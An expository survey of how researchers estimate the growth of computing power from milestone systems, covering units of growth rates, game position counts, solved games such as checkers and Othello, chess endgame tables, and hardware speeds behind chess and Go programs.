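# Estimating the Long-Run Growth of Computation from Milestone Systems

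## What is measured and which systems count as milestones

The long-run growth of computation is the rate at which computing power has risen since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Researchers often estimate it by choosing well-known programs from different decades, calculating how much computation each one used, and converting the difference into a yearly rate. Economists want the figure because cheaper computing has raised productivity. AI researchers want it because much of their field's recent progress came from larger training runs, and many forecasts assume those runs will keep growing.

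Published rates differ enormously. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the computing power behind chess programs grew by about 38% a year from 1957 to 2019. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, in *AI and Compute* (2018), found that the computation used to train leading AI systems grew more than tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. At the chess rate a hundredfold increase takes 14 years. At the AI rate it takes less than two. (AI training has since slowed a little: the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks computing, has the figure for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020.)

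The two figures may both be right, because they measure different things. Thompson and colleagues counted the board positions a chess program examines each second, which is a speed. Amodei and Hernandez counted all the operations used to train a system, over days or weeks, on as many chips as its developers were willing to pay for.

### Four quantities

People use "computing power" to mean at least four things: the size of a problem, the speed of a machine, the total number of operations a program performs, and the number of operations a dollar buys.

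Problem size is the number of possibilities in a task. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible configurations in chess and about 130,000 in Go, which is played with stones on a 19 × 19 board. The rules of a game fix these numbers, so problem size rises only when programmers move on to a harder game.

Machine speed is the number of operations a computer performs each second. The usual unit is FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal (floating-point) numbers. Chess programmers count positions per second instead. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used a broader measure, the number of times a machine can complete a fixed set of tasks in a given time. He set hand calculation at one, so a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has roughly one unit of computer power.

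The total operations a program uses from start to finish depend on running time and the number of chips as well as on speed. AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of that speed, which gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For a learning system, this total is called training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that it normally covers only the final training run, because papers often leave out the trial runs before it. Amodei and Hernandez preferred training compute to the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre because they thought it most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

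Operations per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of computation that a dollar buys, usually after adjusting for inflation. It can stay flat while total computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 while their price-performance hardly improved, so nearly all of the growth came from higher spending.

The four quantities can grow at very different rates. Suppose a courier firm starts with one van in a town of 1,000 addresses and ten years later serves a city of 100,000 addresses. It now has ten vans, each going one and a half times as fast and on the road for twice as many hours, so together they cover 30 times the distance in a year. A dollar pays for twice as many kilometres, so the annual bill has risen 15-fold. Over the ten years, the task has grown by 58% a year, the speed by 4%, the total distance by 41%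 and the distance per dollar by 7%.

The growth rate of the same stock of hardware can depend on what is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published an estimate that the world's chips could do 4.6 times as much "agentic inference" (running AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) as a year earlier. Measured in 8-bit operations, capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6.

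### Units of growth

Authors also report growth in different units. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then:

- its percentage growth is 100 × (*g* − 1), so fivefold growth is 400% a year and not 500%;
- its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year is log₁₀ *g*;
- its doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by the OOMs per year, since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301.

For the chess programs, growth of 0.14 OOMs per year means *g* = 10^0.14 = 1.38, or 38% per year. The doubling time is 0.301 / 0.14 = 2.15 years, or about 26 months.

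| Quantity | Factor per year | % per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second, chess programs, 1957–2019 | 1.38 | 38% | 0.14 | 26 months | Thompson and colleagues |
| Transistors on a chip, doubling every two years | 1.41 | 41% | 0.15 | 24 months | Moore's law |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 49% | 0.17 | 21 months | Epoch AI |
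| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 150% | 0.40 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 400% | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, leading AI systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 1,050% | 1.06 | 3.4 months | OpenAI |

Nordhaus gives logarithmic growth rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor *g*, so his figures also need converting before they are compared with ordinary percentage rates. At 2 or 3% a year the difference is negligible, but a quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% in ordinary terms and by 69% in his. Without the conversion, his rates look too slow.

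Nearly every author uses Moore's law, in the second row, as a comparison. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. He later revised the pace downward. Nordhaus gives the revised doubling time as 18 months, while Sevilla and colleagues use the more common two years. Over 50 years, a two-year doubling multiplies a quantity by 34 million and an 18-month doubling by 11 billion. Moore was counting components, and a chip with twice the transistors need not be twice as fast. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

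### Choosing the systems

A milestone system is a program or model that researchers choose as a data point because it was a notable advance for its time. Researchers use such systems partly because no common test covers the whole history of computers. Nordhaus had to rate the earliest machines by the time they took to add numbers. He used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation for machines built between the Second World War and about 1975, and modern benchmark suites for later ones. Estimates for early machines still differed by as much as a factor of three. Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a blog post on the surviving data, describes several scales from the period. One is a 1980 list that rates 237 computers in thousands of operations per second, calculated from the timings of individual instructions. Another is the Whetstone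 benchmark, whose results came from running an actual program.

Famous programs are better documented. For chess, Thompson and colleagues could draw on match records from chess associations, research papers, books and databases that enthusiasts keep. Go information was harder to find, so they also wrote to developers and players. Their analysis of computing power in Go starts in 1990 because they still found so little about the machines that ran early programs. In protein folding, where researchers compete to predict the shapes of molecules, they went through about 200 papers and could extract computing figures for five systems.

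Records are sparse again for the newest AI systems, this time because companies keep their figures private. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models, and that most of those released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. His statement appears in ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Outside estimates for recent models can therefore be far off, even though these models are much better known than any system from the 1960s.

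Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems dating from 1952 to 2022. With few exceptions, a system had to include an explicit learning component, report experimental results, and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance on the state of the art, or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to gather citations, so the team relied on its own judgment for those. They then dropped five systems whose training compute was unusually low for their date, many of them from newer fields such as poker and hide-and-seek.

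The team acknowledges that this biases their set towards academic papers, work in English, and models that are large and recent. The set includes only 19 systems from 1952 to 2009, but 98 from the dozen or so years after that.

Amodei and Hernandez had chosen differently, and their choice matters more. They looked for results that were well known, came with enough information for an estimate, and "used a lot of compute for their time". The last condition selects systems by the quantity under study, so the resulting trend describes the systems that used the most compute rather than the field as a whole. That may be what a forecaster wants. OpenAI's appendix lists important results that used modest amounts of compute. One, from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A Google translation system published the year before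 used nearly 900 times as much.

Epoch AI now maintains Sevilla's dataset under changed rules. A model now counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the cost of the costliest model so far, if that is more). Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion. The cost rule admits expensive models whether or not they broke new ground, so "notable" has moved some way towards meaning "large". Epoch AI ties a separate label explicitly to size. Its *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it came out. Coverage has improved far more for recent years than for early ones. In June 2026 the database held 3,545 models, notable or not, and only 215 of them dated from before 2010.

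### Games as milestones

Board games supply many of the oldest milestones, because a match against a person gives a clear result. Most chess programs look ahead at positions that could arise and score how promising each one is. This is called game-tree search, because the possible futures branch like a tree. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means scoring 10⁴ positions, and looking six plies ahead means scoring 10⁶. A machine ten times as fast can search one ply further in the same time. Programmers can also have the program discard weak-looking moves early or evaluate each position more carefully, but careful evaluation takes computation too. The number of positions scored per second therefore depends on how the program works as well as on the hardware.

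Elo ratings measure how well a person or program plays, based on game results. The difference *D* between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game as 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5, a gap of 200 points gives 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. In July 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, and the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken at face value, the gap of 665 points means that Carlsen at his peak would have scored about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. But programs are now rated on games against one another, so the comparison with people is loose. Elo is also a scale of results, and a player with twice the rating is not twice as good in any useful sense.

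Four game programs come up again and again in estimates of long-run growth.

| Year | System | What it did | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Alex Bernstein's chess program | Played full games of chess on an IBM 704 mainframe | No |
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel's checkers program | Improved its play through experience, as Samuel described in an IBM journal that year | Yes |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match while examining 200 million positions per second | Not in the main; its designers largely set how it judged positions |
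| 2015–2016 | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, then Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 | Yes |

Thompson and colleagues date Deep Blue's victory to 1996, the year in which it won a game against Kasparov but lost the match.

The last column determines which estimates can include a program. Samuel's program and AlphaGo both learned, so their total training compute can be estimated. Bernstein's program never trained, and Deep Blue had no comparable training run, so only their playing speed can be estimated. A growth rate can't be calculated from Deep Blue's positions per second and AlphaGo's training compute, because the first is a speed and the second is a total.

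## The size of a game as a measure of computing power

The number of positions that can arise in a board game limits what a computer can do when the task is to solve the game, and for that task the counts give more plausible rates of growth in computing power. They don't work for programs that only play the game. Go has vastly more positions than chess, and a program beat one of the best Go players 19 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Dividing Go's count by that of chess overestimates the growth in computing power between the two wins by more than a hundred orders of magnitude, because game programs look at almost none of the positions.

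### Counting positions and games

State-space complexity is the number of different legal positions that can arise in a game. Game-tree complexity is the number of positions at the ends of the search tree needed to establish the result from the opening position when both sides play perfectly. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides on a survey of the field, gives both definitions. Game-tree complexity is usually much larger, because players can reach the same position by several orders of moves and the tree includes every route.

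Authors estimate the size of a game tree by raising the typical number of legal moves to the power of the typical game length. Chess has about 35 moves per position and 80 plies per game, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 plies per game, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰. Both results match the figures in Hsu (2018), *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*. The estimate includes many lines of play that a proof could skip, so it overstates the number in the definition.

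Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best-known early count for chess in 1950. He worked out the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares:

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶) ≈ 10⁴³

Here 64!/32! would be the number of placements if every piece were different. The other terms remove the duplicates created by swapping identical pieces: eight pawns on each side, and six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The formula leaves out every position that follows a capture, and it includes positions with pawns on squares they can never reach. Shannon also estimated that about 10¹²⁰ games were possible, assuming 40 moves by each side and about a thousand ways to play each pair of moves.

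Later researchers looked for upper bounds by counting all arrangements that obey some of the rules, so their totals include impossible ones. Chess Programming Wiki's *John Tromp* lists two such bounds for chess, about 10^45.9 by the computer scientist John Tromp and 10^46.25 by Shirish Chinchalkar. Tromp thinks both need better documentation before anyone can verify them, according to the page. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, and *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) both use a higher figure, 10^47. Tromp told Motherboard in 2016 that nobody would ever know the exact number for chess.

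In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) give two counts of checkers positions that differ 500-fold. They began with 5³², or about 2 × 10²², because each of the 32 playable squares can be empty or hold an ordinary piece or a king of either colour. Limiting each side to 12 pieces and barring ordinary pieces from the row where they turn into kings left 5 × 10²⁰. Many of these positions still can't occur. For example, no game can reach a board with all 24 pieces present and ten of them kings, because the rules force players to capture. They then counted only positions with a plausible number of kings and a difference of no more than two pieces between the sides, which left just under 10¹⁸. Plaat gives 10¹⁸ for checkers and Hsu gives 10²¹.

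The positions in a game can sometimes be counted exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. Hsu's table lists 10¹⁴ positions for the game. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) confirmed earlier exact counts, which put the number at about 4.5 × 10¹², less than a twentieth of Hsu's figure.

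Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so the number of legal positions is at most 3³⁶¹, which MathWorld gives as 1.74 × 10¹⁷². An arrangement of stones is legal only if every connected group touches an empty point. In an internet discussion that began in 1992, Achim Flammenkamp used simulation to estimate that 1.2% of all arrangements are legal. Sampling works well here because legal positions are common enough to turn up in a random sample.

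Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, then replaced the estimate with an exact number of 171 digits, about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. His program fills the board point by point and stores only the colours of the last 19 points, how the stones there connect, and which of them still need an empty neighbour. Huge numbers of partly filled boards match in all these details, so the program can treat them as a single entry with a count attached. The work took more than 250,000 processor-hours in 2015, compared with more than 50,000 for the 18 × 18 board. Even for counting positions, then, about five times the computation was enough for a game with 3 × 10¹⁷ times as many positions.

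The table lists the games in the order in which machines reached the top level of play.

| Year | Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² (often given as 10¹⁴) | 10²¹ | Two people solved it independently |
| 1992 | Backgammon | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | no standard figure | TD-Gammon reached world-class level |
| 1994 | Checkers | 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²⁰ | 10³¹ | Chinook took the title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness |
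| 1997 | Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 |
| 1997 | Chess | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁷ | 10¹²³ | Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| 2016 | Go | 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 10³⁶⁰ | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | Shogi (Japanese chess) | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ | Ponanza beat the holder of the Meijin title |
| 2019 | StarCraft, a video game of war and resources | 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | no standard figure | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league, though it won no match for the world title |

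### From chess to Go

Assuming 10⁴⁷ positions for chess in 1997 and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go in 2016, the number of positions grew by 123 orders of magnitude in 19 years, or 6.5 a year. If computing power had grown at the same rate, it would have increased three-million-fold every year and doubled every 17 days.

According to published figures, the hardware behind the later program was about 7,500 times as fast as the hardware behind the earlier one. That is an increase of 3.9 OOMs in 19 years, or 0.2 OOMs a year, which is equivalent to 60% annual growth and a doubling time of about 18 months. At that pace, a 10¹²³-fold increase would take about 600 years.

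Measuring the size of the same two games in other ways gives different rates. Game-tree complexity rises by 237 OOMs between chess and Go, or 12.5 a year. The number of configurations after each player has made one move rises from 400 to about 130,000, or 0.13 OOMs (36%) a year. Extending the series from Go to StarCraft gives an increase of 1,515 OOMs in three years. These rates reflect the rules of the games and the choice of what to count, rather than the computers that played them.

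### How programs avoid the search

Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ in the roughly three minutes allowed for a tournament move. That is less than one in 10³⁶ of the positions in chess. Examining all of them at that speed would have taken 10³¹ years.

Deep Blue could examine such a small share of positions because it looked only a limited distance ahead. With *w* moves in each position, a search *d* plies deep has *w*^*d* positions to score, regardless of how many the whole game contains. Igami describes Deep Blue's scoring formula as a weighted sum of 8,150 features, such as the value of the remaining pieces and the safety of the king, with weights that IBM's team and its chess advisers adjusted by hand.

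Alpha-beta pruning reduces the computation much further without changing the answer. Suppose you can play move A or move B, and your opponent has two replies to each. You look at A first and find that the replies leave you with scores of 3 and 6. Your opponent will choose the 3, so A is worth 3 to you. Then you look at B and find that the first reply leaves you with 2. You can skip the second reply, because your opponent can already hold B to 2 or less, which makes A the better move.

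In the best case alpha-beta has to score only

*w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

positions, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. To show that a position is good for you, you need one good move of your own at each turn but an answer to every move of your opponent's, so the tree widens only at every second ply. That roughly halves the exponent. A full chess search 12 plies deep would have to score 35¹² positions, or 3.4 × 10¹⁸, and would have kept Deep Blue busy for more than 500 years. The best case is 3.7 billion positions, about 18 seconds' work.

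Alpha-beta saves the most work when a program looks at the best move first, and it saves nothing if the program looks at the worst moves first. Plaat reports that strong programs come close to the best case, because the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

Go programs built on this design stayed at amateur level. A chess program can make a fair first guess at who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but Go programmers never found a comparable rule for judging who controls which territory. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much stronger by sampling possible continuations instead of trying every move. AlphaGo combined it with neural networks. One network predicted which moves human experts would choose. Another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, after training on games that AlphaGo's own networks had played against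 each other.

AlphaGo's developers reported that in the match against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. So the game with 10¹²³ times as many positions needed a search of fewer positions. (Each one cost far more arithmetic, since a neural network had to process it, which is one reason the hardware ratio still came out in the thousands.)

### The order in which games fell

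The sizes in the table mostly rise with the years, which is probably why the idea seems plausible. Backgammon is the usual counterexample, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the estimate used for checkers. By Plaat's figures, backgammon has 10²⁰ positions and checkers has 10¹⁸, yet machines mastered backgammon two years earlier. If checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ positions instead, machines mastered the two games in order of size.

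The number of moves available in a position is a better test. According to Plaat, a typical backgammon position has about 250 possible actions, the same as in Go, yet computers mastered backgammon 24 years sooner. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a small neural network that started from random play and reached the level of an intermediate human player just by playing against itself. Adding a simple search and some hand-made features was enough for it to master the game. Its accurate evaluation of positions largely replaced the deep search that chess programs use.

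Two other pairs of games fit the theory even less well. Computers beat the human champions at Othello and chess in the same year, though chess has at least 10¹⁵ times as many positions. They beat the shogi champion a year after the Go champion, though shogi has 10⁹⁹ times fewer positions than Go. The date of a match depends partly on when a champion agrees to play, so a gap of one year means little in itself. But if size had determined the order, computers would have won at shogi long before Go.

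A large game also isn't necessarily a hard one. Schaeffer and Lake describe a game on a Go board in which two players take turns placing stones on empty points, and the first to place 181 wins. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, just like Go, but takes no skill, because the player who moves first always wins. In another game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever can't move loses. The pile can be any size, so the number of positions has no limit. But a player who always leaves a multiple of three can't lose, so only three kinds of position matter.

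Those games are easy because what a player learns about one position applies to countless others. Chess works the same way to a lesser degree, since otherwise nobody could get better at it. A program that examines a billion of chess's 10⁴³ positions has seen almost none of them, so its task would hardly change if there were 10¹²⁰.

Computer scientists also define a game's difficulty formally, by how fast the work of finding a winning strategy grows as the board gets larger. This measure doesn't follow the counts either. Bläser and Czerner (2026) review the results for chess and checkers in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete*. Under a rule that declares a draw after a long stretch without progress, both games are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Without that rule, both move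 to a harder class, and if players may never repeat a position, both move to a still harder one. The two games are in the same class as each other under all three rules, although real chess has more than 10²⁰ times as many positions as real checkers. Bläser and Czerner also prove that a version of Go with a ban on repetition belongs to the hardest of these classes. These results concern boards of any size, so they don't give the amount of work for an 8 × 8 or 19 × 19 board.

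### Solved games

Beating a champion requires only better play than the champion's. Solving a game requires a proof, and here the number of positions starts to matter. A game counts as solved once someone has established its outcome under perfect play, by computation or proof. There are three levels:

- In an ultra-weak solution the result is known but not how to achieve it. The first player wins at Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, but on large boards nobody knows the winning strategy.
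- A weak solution includes a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position.
- A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

A strong solution has to cover the whole state space, but a weak one can leave out most of it, for the same reason that alpha-beta search can. Schaeffer and Lake estimated in 1996 that a proof for checkers might need as few as 10⁹ positions, the square root of 10¹⁸, but said the hard part was finding the right ones.

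In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, after a computation that had run on and off since 1989. Working backward from the end of the game, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, then three, using the earlier results each time. By 2005 they had covered every position with up to ten pieces, 3.9 × 10¹³ in all. They also searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached a position in this database, which they estimate took about another 10¹⁴ positions. The total, 1.4 × 10¹⁴, is about one in 3.6 million of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions in checkers, and 140,000 times the minimum that Schaeffer and Lake had hoped for.

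The project's team computed the databases for up to eight pieces twice, which measures the growth of computing better than any comparison between games because the task stayed the same. The first computation took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, and the second, in 2001, took a month. Counting from the middle of the first run, that is an 84-fold gain in about eight and a half years, or 0.23 OOMs a year (68%). This figure is rough because the number of computers and the quality of the code may also have changed.

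Connect Four was solved in 1988, 19 years before checkers. James Allen solved it first, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. According to Hsu, the effort took more than 300 hours on a Sun-4 workstation. If the machine examined between 1,000 and 10,000 positions a second, a plausible range for a workstation of that time, it examined roughly 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ positions in total.

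The next large game was Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, treating mirror images as the same, and picked out 2,587 whose results would together settle the game. To prove those results, he solved 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and his program examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in the process. He measured its speed at about 12 million positions a second for each gigahertz of each processor core, so the search would take around 1,300 years on a single 3 GHz core. At the same speed, examining all 10²⁸ positions would take about nine trillion years.

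These three proofs give two sets of growth rates.

| Interval | By total positions | By positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four (1988) to checkers (2007) | 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10²⁰: 0.35 OOMs a year, or 125% | 10⁹–10¹⁰ to 1.4 × 10¹⁴: 0.22–0.27 OOMs a year, or 65–86% |
| Checkers (2007) to Othello (2023) | 5 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁸: 0.46 OOMs a year, or 186% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸: 0.25 OOMs a year, or 79% |

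The rates in the middle column depend heavily on whose counts one uses. With the exact figure for Connect Four, the first rate becomes 165%. With 10¹⁸ positions for checkers and the old 10¹⁴ for Connect Four, it falls to 62%. The rates in the last column are steadier and not far above the 60% a year that the hardware behind Deep Blue and AlphaGo suggests. But they reflect larger budgets as well as faster machines. Connect Four was solved on one workstation, the checkers team used an average of 50 computers in the last year of its project, and Takizawa used his employer's supercomputer. The rates also depend on how well each proof avoided unnecessary work. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that they could have solved checkers with only 3.3 million of the 15 million positions they had searched in detail.

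The choice of games matters even more. Oren Patashnik solved Qubic, a three-dimensional form of noughts and crosses with about 10³⁰ positions, in 1980, eight years before anyone solved the far smaller Connect Four. Go-Moku, or five in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions, yet Allis and his colleagues solved it in the first half of the 1990s, more than a decade before checkers was solved. In both games a player can make threats that leave the opponent hardly any choice, so a proof has few branches. The survey that Hsu's slides summarise concludes that whether researchers can solve a game depends more on how difficult its decisions are than on how many positions it has. If the table had used Go-Moku instead of checkers, the first rate by total positions would have been at least 13 OOMs a year.

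Strong solutions offer less room for such shortcuts, though a good method still helps. Hsu puts the limit of complete enumeration at about 10¹¹ positions in 1994 and about 10¹³ since 2007, a growth rate of 0.15 OOMs a year, or 43%. In 2025 Böck produced a complete table of results for Connect Four in 47 hours, using one core of a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. In 2014 another team had estimated that its method would need 93 days on a machine with 192 GB. Most of that gain probably came from the program, since Böck's machine had less memory and he used only one core. His program works on whole sets of positions at once, represented as logical formulas, and describes each board with 50 yes-or-no variables, where an earlier method used 85.

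Other recent solutions involve smaller games. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves a one-player number puzzle on a reduced board. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) introduces a level of solution between weak and strong, in which a program must also exploit its opponent's mistakes, and tests it on 6 × 6 Othello. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (October 2026) adds new results for small Go boards. Takizawa thinks that chess may be the next major game to be solved, but that it may take a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers.

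### Chess endgame tables

Chess endgame tables are a partial strong solution of the game, giving the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The work grows steeply with each extra piece. Igami puts the five-piece tables at 7.05 gigabytes and the six-piece tables at 1.2 terabytes, 170 times as much.

Deep Blue had the complete five-piece tables in 1997. A team using Moscow's Lomonosov supercomputer finished the seven-piece set in 2012. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the free chess site Lichess, reports that Bojun Guo completed a more compact public version in 2018. The work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

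The eight-piece tables are still incomplete. Lichess' *Op1* announced the release of 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) of them, made with Marc Bourzutschky, which cover a large share of the positions that come up in practice. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* puts the full set at more than 700 terabytes, so roughly nine-tenths of the data is still missing.

If each extra piece multiplies the work by 170, going from five pieces to seven meant a 29,000-fold increase in work. That is growth of 0.30 OOMs (98%) a year if measured from 1997 to 2012, or 0.21 OOMs (63%) a year if measured from 1997 to 2018. At the faster rate, the complete eight-piece tables should have appeared by 2020, while at the slower rate they are due around 2029.

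## The speed of the machines behind chess, Go and applied programs

A machine's speed is closer to what people usually mean by computing power than the size of the game it plays. The broadest set of speed figures comes from Thompson and colleagues, who tracked computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. The growth rates range from 38% a year in chess to 145% a year in protein folding, and four of the five rates describe a real trend. But the units differ between fields, and changing the unit can make the same machine look hundreds of times faster or slower.

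### Growth rates in five fields

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computing power against time. The slope is the growth in OOMs a year. R² is the share of the logarithm's variation that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean every point lay exactly on the line. The 95% ranges in the table follow from the test statistics they published.

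| Field | Years | Unit | Observations | OOMs per year | Growth per year | 95% range | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2019 | Positions per second | 43 | 0.14 | 38% | 33% to 43% | 0.88 |
| Go | 1990–2018 | Billions of FLOP/s | 109 | 0.29 | 95% | 81% to 110% | 0.74 |
| Weather forecasting | 1956–2017 | Billions of FLOP/s | 27 | 0.18 | 51% | 49% to 54% | 0.98 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 1999–2020 | Billions of FLOP/s | 22 | 0.23 | 70% | 60% to 80% | 0.94 |
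| Protein folding | 2015–2021 | Total operations | 5 | 0.39 | 145% | a 94% fall to a hundredfold rise | 0.16 |

(Some of the totals in the paper's text imply other rates.)

The protein-folding rate is too uncertain to use, because it comes from only five systems and the data fit a steep fall in computing power about as well as a very steep rise. Thompson and colleagues also partly guessed one of the five points, by assuming that AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's first protein-folding program, used four times as much computation as a similar program called ProSPr.

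The weather and oil figures lie close to their trend lines, probably because each series follows the successive supercomputers of one organisation. The weather series records the capacity of the whole computer system at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), not the computation used for one forecast. Forecasters told Thompson and colleagues that the time allowed for a forecast had hardly changed, because the agency has to publish on schedule, so capacity and computation per forecast should have grown together. For oil, the team had meant to study four companies. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its drilling success rate jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next, which they didn't believe. The 70% figure therefore comes from BP alone and may not hold for the industry.

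Gabriel Manso, a co-author of the paper, collected the chess and Go figures by hand for his undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília. His chess data covered 46 machines, 35 of which had a published number of positions per second. For eight more, Thompson and colleagues estimated that number from the depth of the program's search or from the processor's speed in millions of instructions per second, using the average relationship among machines with both figures. This assumes that the eight programs were typically efficient, but efficiency is one of the things that varied most.

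For Go, the team added up the speeds of all the chips a program ran on. Makers publish the speed of graphics chips, but for ordinary processors Manso had to multiply the number of cores by the clock speed and by the operations each core can do per cycle. The total is the most the hardware could do, which no program reaches, though some get much closer than others.

Many of the Go records came from a list kept by an enthusiast, Nick Wedd, who warns on computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that the hardware varied enormously. At an event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics chips). This variation is one reason the Go figures scatter so widely. A typical Go program lies above or below the line by a factor of more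 than eight, compared with six for a typical chess program.

### Positions per second

A chess program that evaluates positions more carefully can search fewer of them a second, and so look as if it runs on a slower computer. The clearest case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and the program Stockfish, with a minute for each move. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero searched 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72.

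On Thompson and colleagues' trend line, a gap of that size corresponds to 21 years, so the two speeds alone would wrongly date AlphaZero's computer to the 1990s. It had four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designed to run neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that a first-generation TPU can do up to 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers. If AlphaZero's TPUs were first-generation, they could do up to 4.6 billion operations for each position it looked at.

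Stockfish later became slower in exchange for evaluating positions better. In a test in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), versions 8 and 11 searched about 7.5 million positions a second, while version 12, which uses a neural network to score positions, searched 4.6 million. In the series, that drop would appear as a loss of a year and a half of hardware progress.

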